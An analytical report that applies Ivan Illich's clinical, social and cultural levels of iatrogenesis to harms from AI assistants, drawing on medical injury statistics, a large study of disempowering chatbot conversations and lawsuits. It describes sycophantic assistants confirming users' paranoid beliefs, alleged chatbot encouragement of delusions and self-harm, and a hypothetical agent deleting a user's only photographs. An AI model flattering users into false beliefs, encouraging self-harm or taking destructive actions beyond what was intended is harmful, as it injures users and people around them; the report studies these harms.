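# Clinical, social and cultural iatrogenesis as a framework for harms from helpful AI

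## Illich's three levels of harm and how they carry over to AI

Iatrogenesis is harm that a treatment or healer causes. The word combines the Greek *iatros*, physician, with *genesis*, origin, and doctors apply it to drug side-effects, surgical injuries and infections that patients catch in hospital. The Austrian priest and social critic Ivan Illich gave it a much wider meaning in *Medical Nemesis* (1975–76). He argued that medicine injures people directly (the clinical level), makes them dependent on professional systems (the social level) and erodes a people's shared ways of coping with difficulty, pain and death (the cultural level). This scheme does not require the helper to be a doctor, so one can also apply it to an AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose model that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. One can ask whom the assistant injures, who can no longer do without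 it, and what people forget how to do.

Illich was a medieval historian and philosopher by training, and Teagarden (2017), in an annotation of *Limits to Medicine*, quotes his admission that "I do not care about health." He was ordained in 1950 and directed a research institute in Cuernavaca, Mexico. His attacks on American missions in Latin America antagonized powerful people in the Church. He faced a formal inquisition in Rome in 1968, and the Vatican imposed a ban on the institute the next year. According to *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, a memoir by David Cayley, a Canadian broadcaster who interviewed him at length, Illich then withdrew from Church service and began to criticize the modern institutions that he believed had descended from the Church, including education and medicine. In keeping with his criticism of medicine, he left a tumour on his cheek untreated, and he smoked opium for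 the pain for years before his death in 2002.

*Medical Nemesis* exists in two versions, the first of which was an open draft. The New York Review of Books noted in April 1975 that Illich was inviting comments for a fuller edition, which appeared in 1976, in London under the title *Limits to Medicine*. Much of the material came from other people's work. Social Science Space's *Pandemic Nemesis* (2024) describes the book as a synthesis of medical sociology, epidemiology and public health with a vision of society from Catholic tradition. Evans (2024), a Welsh general practitioner, points out in his reassessment, *Ivan Illich’s Medical Nemesis at 50*, that Illich invented neither "iatrogenesis" nor "medicalisation". Illich's own contribution was to combine these ideas in one indictment and to claim that the less visible harms are the graver ones.

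### Acting for oneself and being managed

All three levels rest on a contrast between autonomous and heteronomous action, which Illich draws in the sixth chapter of *Medical Nemesis*. Autonomous action is what people do for themselves and each other, such as learning by watching and trying, walking, nursing a sick child or recovering the use of a broken leg. Heteronomous action is what an outside agency does for them or manages on their behalf, as when schools teach them, vehicles carry them and clinics treat them. Illich complained that industrial societies measure only heteronomous output. Their statistics include graduates, passenger-miles and operations but not a mother tongue learned at home, so they can't show whether people overall are getting better or worse at meeting their needs.

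Tools can serve both autonomous and heteronomous action. Illich counted bicycles, printing presses and even X-ray equipment among the industrial products that can make autonomous action more effective. Harm occurs when heteronomous supply crowds out people's own efforts. For example, cyclists stop riding on the road because the traffic has become intolerable, and patients who used to treat their own ailments now need a prescription for the same remedies.

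An AI assistant can help people act for themselves or act in their place. A tenant who asks one to explain her lease, then argues with her landlord herself, is using it as a tool to act for herself. If she lets it handle the whole dispute, she may get a better result but be no more able to handle the next one. Illich would not have condemned even this outright, because he thought complex services, chosen with judgment, had a place in a culture that fostered self-care. He thought the damage began past a threshold where using an institution deprives people of what they set it up to provide. He called this counterproductivity.

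### The levels as Illich first defines them

Illich's first chapter defines clinical iatrogenesis in a narrow sense and a wide one. The narrow sense covers only illnesses that would not have arisen without sound, recommended treatment. The wide sense, which Illich adopts, covers every clinical condition for which "remedies, physicians, or hospitals are the pathogens". It includes harm from wrong drugs, contaminated batches, needless operations and doctors acting out of fear of a lawsuit. The definition does not require fault, because Illich thought most of the damage came from well-trained people following accepted procedure. In research hospitals, for example, by his figures one patient in five acquired an illness from the care, and one in thirty of those cases ended in death.

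The AI counterpart to clinical iatrogenesis is a chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a child's fever medicine. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (2025) warns that general-purpose models generate convincing but false medical information, which could lead to misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment. Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’* cites a January 2026 report in which OpenAI said that over 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health queries. This evidence shows how harm could occur and how many people could be exposed to it, but not how many have been injured.

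Illich defines social iatrogenesis in Part II of *Medical Nemesis* as impairments to health that come from the social and economic changes which the institutional shape of health care has made "attractive, possible, or necessary". His medical examples include homes that have become "inhospitable to birth, sickness, and death". A family that wants to keep a dying grandfather at home may find that the flat has no room for him, that no nurse will call, and that the neighbours think them negligent. The family has lost this option because everyone else arranged things around the hospital, even though no doctor injured anybody. Illich calls the extreme of this condition a radical monopoly, in which one kind of service becomes impractical to do without, whoever sells it. With AI, a firm might set its deadlines on the assumption that every employee uses an assistant, and an employee who would rather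 work without one could no longer keep up.

The loss at the cultural level is harder to see. In the introduction to Part III of *Medical Nemesis*, Illich writes that traditional cultures gave people the means to make pain tolerable, sickness understandable and "the shadow of death meaningful". He called this inheritance the art of suffering, and he accused medicine of treating everything it dealt with as a malfunction to remove. Deathbed customs are a fair illustration, since relatives once knew what to say and do themselves and now call someone else. Illich also says the word "suffering" has become almost useless for describing a realistic human response, because it now suggests superstition or a taste for pain. An AI version might be a society in which "writing" has come to mean asking an AI for a text, and a person who writes a letter of condolence without help seems eccentric. Whether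 the old art deserved to survive is a separate question, and Evans, who spent a career with patients in intractable pain, finds Illich's view of it romantic.

### Definitions that shift

Illich did not keep to these definitions. When he reviews his argument at the start of Part III, he describes clinical iatrogenesis as the result when "organic coping capacity is replaced by heteronomous management", which is a different idea from injury. An antibiotic that upsets a patient's normal bacteria and lets in a resistant infection fits both definitions, because it harms the patient and displaces one of the body's own defences, while harm from a dirty syringe fits only the earlier one.

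Illich's definition of the third level changed too. In the 1975 draft he called it "structural" iatrogenesis. The summary in The New York Review of Books defined it as whatever undermines people's trust in themselves as largely self-healing organisms. The first chapter of the later edition describes the destruction of people's potential to deal with their weakness "in a personal and autonomous way". In Part III, a whole culture loses its programmes for eating, working, mourning and dying. Because the definition shifts from self-confidence to personal capacity to a common inheritance, readers can usually find a sentence in Illich to support calling something cultural iatrogenesis.

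In this report, "clinical" harm from AI means direct injury to the person helped, as in Illich's first chapter, and "cultural" harm means the loss of a people's shared capacity to cope by their own means, as in Part III. Part III also words the clinical level differently, as outside management replacing a person's capacity. Under that wording, even asking an assistant to split a restaurant bill would count as an injury, as would every other use, so AI would be harmful by definition before anyone had examined a case. The wording would also miss direct injuries. A man who ends up in hospital after taking a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, when he would once have asked a pharmacist, has lost no capacity of his own, because he only exchanged one outside source for another.

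The drawback of this choice is that direct injury no longer depends on the contrast between autonomous and heteronomous action, which makes the first level somewhat less connected to the other two. This seems tolerable, even useful, because a critic who rejects Illich's ideal of autonomy can still accept a count of the injured.

### Four cases

A wrong drug dose is clearly a clinical harm, but it can also have a social cause. If the local surgery has closed its telephone line and sends callers to a chatbot, that arrangement partly caused the overdose. Illich defines the social level by how harm reaches people, so one event can belong to both levels. It makes sense to count the injury once and record the arrangement separately.

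An employer's requirement to use AI belongs at the social level, even if every answer the assistant gives is correct. But the requirement alone is weak evidence of social harm. Employers have always prescribed tools, and if a worker can move to a comparable job without the rule, it is little more than a workplace policy. The case becomes serious in Illich's sense when the whole trade has changed so much that a competent person can no longer earn a living in it without AI.

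The case of the student who can no longer write unaided is hard to classify, because nothing went wrong in any single exchange and the essays were good. Yet the help left the student with a lasting impairment. Illich lists addiction among the clinical harms of drugs, which is a fair precedent for counting slow effects on one person, so the case starts at the clinical level. It also has a social cause if the school sets so much work that only students with assistants can finish it, or if it has dropped the exercises in which they would have practised.

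The student's case is not cultural iatrogenesis, though the first chapter's phrase "personal and autonomous way" might suggest it. Other people still write, teachers still know how to teach writing, and the student can go to one of them. The level of harm would be the same if many students were affected. Scientific American reported in 2026 on studies in which reliance on AI degraded the abilities of physicians and software engineers, and on a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills to over-reliance on it. The worry does not establish a loss, and if anything it counts against the cultural reading, because people who worry about losing a skill still think that a doctor ought to have it.

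A society that no longer values unaided writing might be an example of Illich's third level, cultural iatrogenesis. This level is hard to test because nobody in such a society would report the problem in a survey, and nobody would complain either if people had sensibly given up a skill they no longer needed. Illich was concerned with how people bear pain, impairment and death, so writing is relevant only to the extent that people use it to cope, by thinking through a trouble on paper or finding words for someone's grief. If people kept doing these things in some other form, the change would be cultural but not iatrogenic.

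### Who counts as the patient

Several writers have already applied the medical term to AI, though they differ on who the patient is. S. Tom de Kok coined "AI-trogenic harm" for unintentional harm that AI causes in health care. His main case in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm* is an Optum algorithm meant to identify patients with complex conditions for preventive care. It relied on biased spending data and overlooked more than half of the Black patients who had such conditions. De Kok argues that these harms interact: bias erodes trust, distrustful patients engage less, and the poorer data that result can deepen the bias. He wants a new word because he thinks iatrogenic harm can usually be traced to a discrete act by a known clinician.

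That objection applies to the way hospitals use the term, but it has little force against Illich, because no single culprit causes the harm at his social and cultural levels, as de Kok partly concedes in a reply to a reader. Although de Kok discusses systems, his own concept stays at the clinical level, with patients harmed by faulty health-care AI. The Optum patients suffered from too little care, whereas Illich's distinctive worry was about people who get plenty of it.

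Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist at Kyoto University, uses all three levels, with the AI model as the patient and alignment as the treatment. Alignment is the training and instructions developers use to make a model's behaviour conform to chosen values. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Fukui placed four language-model agents in a simulated closed facility for seven simulated days. A filter blocked one agent's remarks on sexual topics, either openly or without telling anyone. He scored each group on an index that rose with private monologue and sexual vocabulary and fell with protective language. Hidden filtering scored higher than open filtering in seven of eight combinations of model and language. He interprets the hidden filter, which disturbs the group and so triggers more filtering, as clinical iatrogenesis. He interprets agents analysing a wrong in private and doing nothing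 about it as social iatrogenesis, and the disappearance of any ethics outside the alignment framework as cultural iatrogenesis.

The evidence is less developed than the theory. Only one of the eight comparisons with uncensored groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and with two of the models in Japanese, the uncensored groups scored worse. A companion preprint with the same main title, Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), covers sixteen languages and reports 1,584 simulations. In its first study, giving alignment instructions to more of the agents in a group of ten lowered the index in English and raised it in Japanese. The preprint calls the third level "structural", the name Illich used in his draft. Later that year, Fukui's *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026) examined the psychiatric assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that its developer, Anthropic,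 had published in April, and suggested that the frame of such an evaluation can also be iatrogenic.

Developers may learn something from these experiments about how groups of models behave. But the experiments bear on Illich's question only by analogy, because a model has no earlier life in which it managed without treatment, and Fukui grants that his agents lack motives, continuity over time and bodies. *Iatrogenesis*, a self-published entry in the You On AI Field Guide, uses the three levels as a template for cognitive harm from AI, with the user as the patient. This report also treats the user as the patient, and covers harms to the people helped and to the people who live among them.

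### The order of the assessment

This report covers injuries first, because they can be counted case by case. It then covers benefits, since a number of injuries means little without an estimate of what the same help prevented. Next is dependence, meaning whether a person who would rather do without an assistant still can. Thresholds follow, because dependence on something useful does little harm until more of it begins to defeat its purpose. Lost capacity is covered separately, because assessing it requires testing people without the assistant and judging which capacities are worth keeping. Design comes last because it depends on knowing which level a harm belongs to. Illich warned that remedies for iatrogenesis tend to produce more of it, in a self-reinforcing loop, and a designer who does not know the level is likely to respond to too much help by adding another helpful feature.

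## Counting direct injuries from AI help

Illich's figure for research hospitals, one patient in five, is almost three times his figure for hospitals in general. *Medical Nemesis* cites a calculation by the United States Department of Health, Education, and Welfare that 7% of all patients suffer compensable injuries in hospital. Both figures could be right, because a compensable injury is one for which a patient might claim money, while Illich's iatrogenic diseases include some that he calls trivial. Anyone who counts the people hurt by AI assistants also has to decide what counts as an injury, whether help that worked as intended can cause one, what to divide the total by, and whose judgment to accept.

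### Where Illich's figures come from

Illich gives no separate reference for the 7%. It may come from the department's large 1973 study. Furrow (1981), in *Iatrogenesis and Medical Error*, cites that study for the point that treatment causes a substantial share of bad medical outcomes, but does not repeat the number.

Illich cites "The Hazards of Hospitalization", a four-page article by J. T. McLamb and R. R. Huntley in the Southern Medical Journal of May 1967, for the one-in-five figure. An earlier study at Yale had found the same proportion. In 1960–61, doctors on the medical wards there filled in a report whenever acceptable care had a bad result, leaving out mistakes by doctors and nurses. Over eight months they recorded 240 such episodes in 198 patients, a fifth of those admitted. They rated 110 episodes minor, 82 moderate and 48 major, and 16 ended in death.

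So one in five is a believable figure for the medical wards of a teaching hospital at that time, if "iatrogenic disease" covers everything from a minor upset to a death. The figure doesn't support Illich's comparison with a restaurant that the police would close for a similar record, because restaurant customers aren't usually seriously ill when they arrive. It also doesn't show that the patients would have done better at home.

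Some later counts were much higher and others much lower. Furrow describes a 1979 study of 815 patients at a university hospital, 36% of whom had at least one iatrogenic illness. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, reviewed 30,121 records from 51 New York hospitals and found a rate of 3.7%. They counted an injury only if medical management caused it and it prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

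| Count | What it included | Patients injured | Patients whose death it caused or hastened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hospital, in *Medical Nemesis* | Any iatrogenic disease, even a trivial one | 20% | about 0.7% |
| Yale medical wards, 1960–61 | Any bad result of acceptable care | 20% | about 1.6% |
| University hospital, 1979, in Furrow | Any iatrogenic illness | 36% | about 2% |
| New York hospitals, 1984, in Brennan and colleagues | Injuries that prolonged the stay or left a disability | 3.7% | about 0.5% |

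The share of patients injured varies almost tenfold, and the share who died varies about fourfold. Some of the spread must reflect real differences, since teaching wards tend to take sicker patients. But the spread also suggests starting any count with the most serious outcomes, because people who disagree about minor injuries can still roughly agree on those.

### Fault, denominators and judges

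Brennan and colleagues count injuries from proper care as adverse events. For example, they include a patient's bad reaction to a drug that a doctor correctly prescribed for the first time. If the doctor knew of the patient's sensitivity, they also call it negligence. They attributed 27.6% of adverse events to negligence, so nearly three-quarters happened without it. A count of injuries from AI that included only malfunctions would miss many of the worst conversations on record, in which the assistant gave users exactly what they asked for.

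The choice of denominator is a less obvious problem. Injured patients at Yale stayed 28.7 days on average, and the others stayed 11.4. Some stayed long because of an injury, and others probably suffered one because they had stayed so long. A rate per admission and a rate per day could therefore rank two wards in opposite order. For AI, the denominator could be conversations, users or hours of use. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,100 a year. If one conversation in 1,300 went badly at random, more than half of such people would have a bad one within the year. If the rate per conversation were the same but the bad ones clustered among a few troubled users, most people would never have one and a few would have dozens.

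Someone then has to judge whether each case counts as an injury. In New York, nurses and records analysts screened the files, and two doctors independently reviewed the suspicious ones. When a second team repeated the work at two hospitals, it agreed with the first in 89% of cases on whether an injury had occurred and in 93% on negligence. After allowing for chance, however, agreement was much weaker on negligence. Kappa, a statistic that runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for injury and only 0.24 for negligence. When something is rare, two reviewers who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if they never pick out the same cases.

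### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The closest AI equivalent to the New York review is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the screening that nurses had done in New York, discarding conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 7% passed, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those from "none" to "severe" on several scales. To protect privacy, no researcher read the raw conversations.

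The authors call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. They looked for three corresponding kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- Value judgment distortion is severe when a user systematically hands moral judgment to the assistant, for instance by trusting nobody else's ethical guidance.
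- Action distortion is severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

In its own summary of the research, Anthropic puts the severe rates at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind.

These averages hide large differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and less than 1% of those on software development. Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, the overall rate understates the potential for distortion when someone asks Claude, for example, whether to leave a husband.

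They also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harms in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. Severe attachment, in which people tie their identity to the assistant, appeared in 1 in 1,200. Severe dependence, in which they cannot get through the day without it, appeared in 1 in 2,500. Authority projection, in which users treat the assistant as a master, a parent or a god, was the rarest, at 1 in 3,900. All four correlated with more distortion. This correlation has the same weakness as the one between long hospital stays and injuries, because people in crisis may already have had distorted beliefs when they came to Claude.

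### Potential harm and actual harm

All these rates measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what they did afterward. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use that control to disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. A severe rating is therefore more like a record of a risky prescription than of an injury.

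The researchers found some evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, they found signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of actual harm for value judgments.

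Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who follow bad advice may never return to report the result. That is plausible, but the figures may also be too high. The researchers tuned the classifiers for actual harm on only a handful of positive examples. Regret also does not prove that the assistant made matters worse, since people regret messages they wrote without help too. Some users almost certainly came to harm, but the evidence does not show how many.

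The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than of the average conversation. Approval fell below average when users showed regret for something they had done, but it stayed above average when they had apparently taken on false beliefs. A person with a false belief, unlike a patient with a broken hip, almost by definition does not know that something is wrong, so users are poor judges of the most common severe distortion in the study.

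Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential also grew over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It grew within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards personal subjects can't be the whole explanation. But only some users rate conversations, and that group may have changed. As models make fewer elementary mistakes, for example, users have fewer of them to complain about, and troubling conversations form a larger share of those rated. The share could therefore grow without any increase in harm, and Sharma and colleagues rightly don't name a cause.

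### How many flags are false

Rare events are difficult to count even with a good classifier. Suppose it examines 1.3 million conversations and flags 1,000 of them, or 1 in 1,300, as severe. Suppose also that it wrongly flags just 0.05% of the clean ones. Since almost all the conversations are clean, that makes about 650 false flags, and 65% of the flags are wrong. The general rule is simple:

share of flags that are false ≈ error rate on clean conversations ÷ share of conversations flagged

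With an error rate of 0.01%, only 13% of the flags would be false. With 0.077%, all of them could be.

Sharma and colleagues do not report this error rate. To check their classifier, they had one person rate 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applies the scales well, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure an error rate this small. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms in 50 clean conversations, its true error rate could be as high as 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would require about 6,000 clean conversations with no false alarms.

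An error rate of 0.05% may be realistic even for a strong model. Because the first screen removed 93% of conversations, the larger model could reach that overall rate by misjudging only about 0.7% of those it saw. Most such mistakes would probably be about how severe a case was. By Anthropic's figures, moderate reality distortion occurs in about 1 conversation in 245, about five times as often as the severe kind. If the classifier labeled one moderate case in ten as "severe", those cases would make up about half of the severe flags. The users in them would still have received dubious validation, though of a milder kind.

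Errors in the other direction make the estimate too low. In the researchers' tests, the first screen discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The 1 in 1,300 figure is therefore useful as an order of magnitude, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Even a low rate produces a large number at the scale on which people use AI. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate that about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. If 65% of the conversations flagged for reality distortion were false positives, about 27,000 a day would remain, or nearly ten million a year. They call 100 million conservative because ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI's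 *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. The calculation assumes that Claude's rates hold for other assistants, which nobody has established. It also counts conversations, not people, and the total means little unless it is compared with the good that the same assistants do.

### Flattery

Sharma and colleagues found that assistants distorted reality mainly by agreeing with users and rarely by inventing things outright. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In a typical severe case, a user says they suspect colleagues or relatives of spying on them, and the assistant replies with words such as "CONFIRMED". The user treats the reply as proof and returns with a larger theory. Most conversations with reality distortion escalated this way, and users usually asked for the validation.

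Training is part of the cause. Developers train models using people's ratings of answers, and people like answers that agree with them. To measure this pressure, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will favour and is used to train assistants. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. On this test, then, ordinary training neither encouraged nor discouraged the harm.

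A flattering answer can also injure somebody outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which found that people with real interpersonal conflicts became less willing to repair the relationship after using a sycophantic model. The other person in the conflict shares the harm, but a count of injured users would leave that person out.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. It also argues that eliminating sycophancy would not be enough, because many users voluntarily hand over their judgment. They ask what to do, accept the answer and come back for the next instruction. This resembles a doctor prescribing whatever the patient demands. Illich would have counted the resulting side effects as clinical iatrogenesis, even if the patient was satisfied.

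### Delusions, self-harm and the courts

The most serious allegations against chatbots concern delusions and suicide. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT users describe the kind of delusions that can develop when a chatbot affirms grandiose or paranoid ideas. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that alleges ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

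Other suits involve people who survived. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit based on a California law and on the advice the chatbot gave a man about mental health treatment. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The accounts in all these suits are the plaintiffs' allegations.

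Case reports can show in detail how an injury might come about, which statistics cannot. Case reports of AI injuries do this better than many medical ones, because a chat log preserves every word the assistant wrote, while a doctor's notes are only a summary. If the log contains encouragement to self-harm from the assistant, that single case is enough to conclude that the assistant did something it should never do.

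A case cannot show how often such things happen, or what would have happened otherwise. Bipolar disorder caused delusions and suicide attempts long before chatbots existed. The man's lawyers may be able to show that ChatGPT encouraged him, but his history cannot show whether it made this episode worse, because we cannot observe the same month without it. Chatbots also have over a billion users, so many people will certainly have a psychotic episode while using one by coincidence. To separate coincidence from cause, researchers could compare similar patients who do and do not use chatbots heavily. A developer could get stronger evidence by giving a less flattering version to a random half of its users and counting the crises in each group.

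The number of lawsuits is no substitute for such a comparison. Somers (1977), in *The Malpractice Controversy and the Quality of Patient Care*, quotes an American health official's 1975 estimate of two million medical injuries a year, about 700,000 of them involving negligence. Patients filed only about 20,000 claims, or one for every hundred injuries. Lawyers turned away 88% of the potential cases brought to them, usually because liability was doubtful or the likely award was too small. Lawsuits over AI probably understate the harm as well, but multiplying them by a hundred would not give a reliable estimate, because lawyers are much more likely to take a case about a child's death than one about a friendship that ended over a message Claude had drafted.

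Figures from developers instead measure how many people in danger are talking to an assistant. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe vulnerability in 31,222 conversations, about 1 in 50. Most contained no explicit mention of self-harm, but a notable number contained passive thoughts of suicide and a smaller number contained active ones. Some users in acute danger refused every suggestion of a crisis line and would speak only to the AI. These figures cannot show that the assistant caused the danger, and it may have been the reason some of these people survived the night.

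### Agents that do the wrong thing

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out actions itself, such as sending email, buying things or changing files. It can injure people while trying to complete the task they gave it. Suppose a man asks an agent to free up space on his computer, and it does so by deleting the only copies of his family photographs. Sharma and colleagues include actions taken on a person's behalf in their definition of disempowerment, but their first screen removed purely technical uses of tools, so an accident like this would probably never have reached their classifier.

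Direct injuries are in some ways easier to count than distorted beliefs. A log can record every step, victims can usually see the loss, and no one has to decide what their authentic values were. Choosing a denominator is harder, because a long task may involve hundreds of steps and small risks add up. If an agent makes a harmful slip in one step out of 10,000, a task of 500 steps has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. The same agent would therefore look much safer if slips were reported per step rather than per task.

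The injured person may also be someone who never chose to use the AI. If an agent sends a false accusation to the wrong person or cancels somebody else's booking, the user may be content and give the agent a thumbs up. Hospitals can count injuries by reviewing their own patients' records, but nobody keeps records on the strangers an agent might affect. A count of agent injuries would need a way for these people to report them.

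### What an injury count misses

Direct injury is the easiest of Illich's three levels to apply to AI. An identifiable person took the wrong dose or sent the disastrous message, and there is usually a written record of the advice. Medicine has also spent decades developing ways to count injuries from treatment, with published definitions, grades of severity and independent reviewers, and researchers can use most of these methods unchanged. It is harder to show that the advice caused the injury, but hospital studies had the same problem with treatment.

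The method misses some harms that better data would not reveal. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out most loss of skill. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered in their sense, because the skill was not essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. This rule is reasonable for their purpose, but it would also exclude many students who can no longer write an essay unaided. Because they rated conversations one at a time, they could also miss a user who gives up many small decisions over a year in conversations that each look harmless.

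A count of direct injuries would also leave out patients whose doctor's surgery has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot, as long as the chatbot answered them correctly.

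## Estimating how much good the helper does: medicine and the fall in death rates

Most people accept that surgeons injure some patients because they believe operations prevent more harm than they cause. Illich thought beliefs of this kind were largely mistaken. In *Medical Nemesis*, he first argues that doctors had little to do with the fall in death rates, and then gives figures for the injuries they inflict. His case needs the first argument because a hospital that injured one patient in five could still be justified if it saved many lives.

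### The argument from dates

Illich reasoned that if a disease was already declining before doctors could treat it, their treatment can't have caused that decline. In New York, he writes, the death rate from tuberculosis fell by almost half between 1812 and 1882, the year Robert Koch isolated the bacillus. It halved again by 1910, and it had fallen by more than nine-tenths before antibiotics became routine after the Second World War. Cholera, dysentery and typhoid also declined with little help from physicians. Between 1860 and 1965, deaths from scarlet fever, diphtheria, whooping cough and measles fell among children up to fifteen, and he says nearly 90% of that fall came before antibiotics and widespread immunization. He cites R. R. Porter's 1971 address to the British Association for this figure.

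Illich attributed the fall in death rates mostly to better nutrition, and partly to housing and to microbes becoming less virulent. He concluded that doctors had affected epidemics "no more profoundly than did priests during earlier times".

He supported this by comparing countries in the Western Hemisphere. Clean water and education were associated with longer life, but no measure of medical treatment was. This is weak evidence, because countries differ in so many ways that comparing their averages can easily miss a treatment that saves thousands of people.

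In the same chapter, Illich concedes that drugs helped to control pneumonia, gonorrhea and syphilis, and that deaths from pneumonia fell by 5 to 8% a year once sulphonamides and antibiotics were on sale. He also concedes that immunization had almost wiped out paralytic polio. Yet he says that medical treatment is "never significantly related" to a fall in the overall burden of disease or a rise in life expectancy. Reason's *Political Nemesis*, a physician's review of the book, accepts much of the argument from dates but rejects the "never". The reviewer points out that care before and after birth had reduced infant deaths, which raises life expectancy.

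Illich could hold both positions partly because of how he defined medicine. He classed smallpox vaccination, contraception and the midwife's soap as nonmedical, even where doctors had discovered their value, because they worked best once they became part of ordinary life. The New York Review of Books objected that this definition left out instruction in health measures, which had been one of medicine's major services. The objection seems right, because if a technique stops counting as medicine once it is cheap and anyone can use it, what remains will always look expensive and ineffective.

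### A mistake of a factor of ten

Illich gives the four New York tuberculosis death rates as 700, 370, 180 and 48 per 10,000. The first, for 1812, would mean that tuberculosis killed 7% of New Yorkers every year. In a city of about 100,000 people, that is around 7,000 deaths a year, enough to halve the population in ten years without births or newcomers. The second, for 1882, is also impossible, because 3.7% is more than the city's death rate from all causes, which was roughly 3%.

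Illich's rates make sense if they are read as deaths per 100,000 people. In the United States, tuberculosis killed about 194 people per 100,000 in 1900 and about 40 in 1945, close to his figures for New York in 1910 and after the war. He also wrongly dates the first sanatorium to 1910. Edward Trudeau had opened one at Saranac Lake, New York, in the 1880s.

The wrong unit doesn't damage the argument, which depends only on proportions. A fall from 700 to 48 is 93% in any unit. If 93% of a decline came before the first effective drug, the drug can account for at most 7% of it, even if it cures every patient who takes it. But that limit depends on the year in which one starts counting, which is a weakness of using proportions.

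However, the decline sped up once drugs arrived. Between 1900 and 1945 the American death rate from tuberculosis fell by about 3.5% a year. In the next ten years, after the introduction of streptomycin and other drugs, it fell from 40 to 9 per 100,000, or about 14% a year. At the old pace it would have been about 28 in 1955. In a population of 165 million, the difference of 19 per 100,000 comes to some 30,000 deaths a year. The drugs probably account for most of that difference, though perhaps not all. The New York Review of Books made the point in 1975 that a cure means everything to a person with tuberculosis, who gets little comfort from the disease becoming rarer.

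### McKeown's elimination of causes

Much of the evidence behind Illich's view came from Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine in Birmingham. Illich cites a 1962 paper by McKeown and R. G. Record, and McKeown set out the full case in *The Role of Medicine* (1976). He used the death registers of England and Wales, which recorded causes of death from the 1830s.

He first divided the fall in the death rate among diseases. Infections accounted for about three-quarters of the fall between the mid-nineteenth century and 1971, and airborne infections alone for about 40%. Tuberculosis accounted for nearly half of the fall in the second half of the nineteenth century.

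McKeown then ruled out possible causes one by one. Medical treatment for most infections came too late to explain the fall in deaths, though he made exceptions for smallpox vaccination and diphtheria antitoxin. Microbes might have become milder, as he thought had happened with scarlet fever, but this seemed unlikely to have happened to many diseases at once. Sewers and clean water could explain the fall in cholera and typhoid, but not directly the fall in tuberculosis, which people catch by breathing. That left greater resistance to infection, which he thought most likely came from better food.

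His figure for streptomycin's benefit depended heavily on the starting date. He estimated that the drug had cut tuberculosis deaths by 51% between 1948, when it came into use, and 1971, but by only 3.2% if counted from 1848. Readers who wanted to belittle medicine quoted the second figure.

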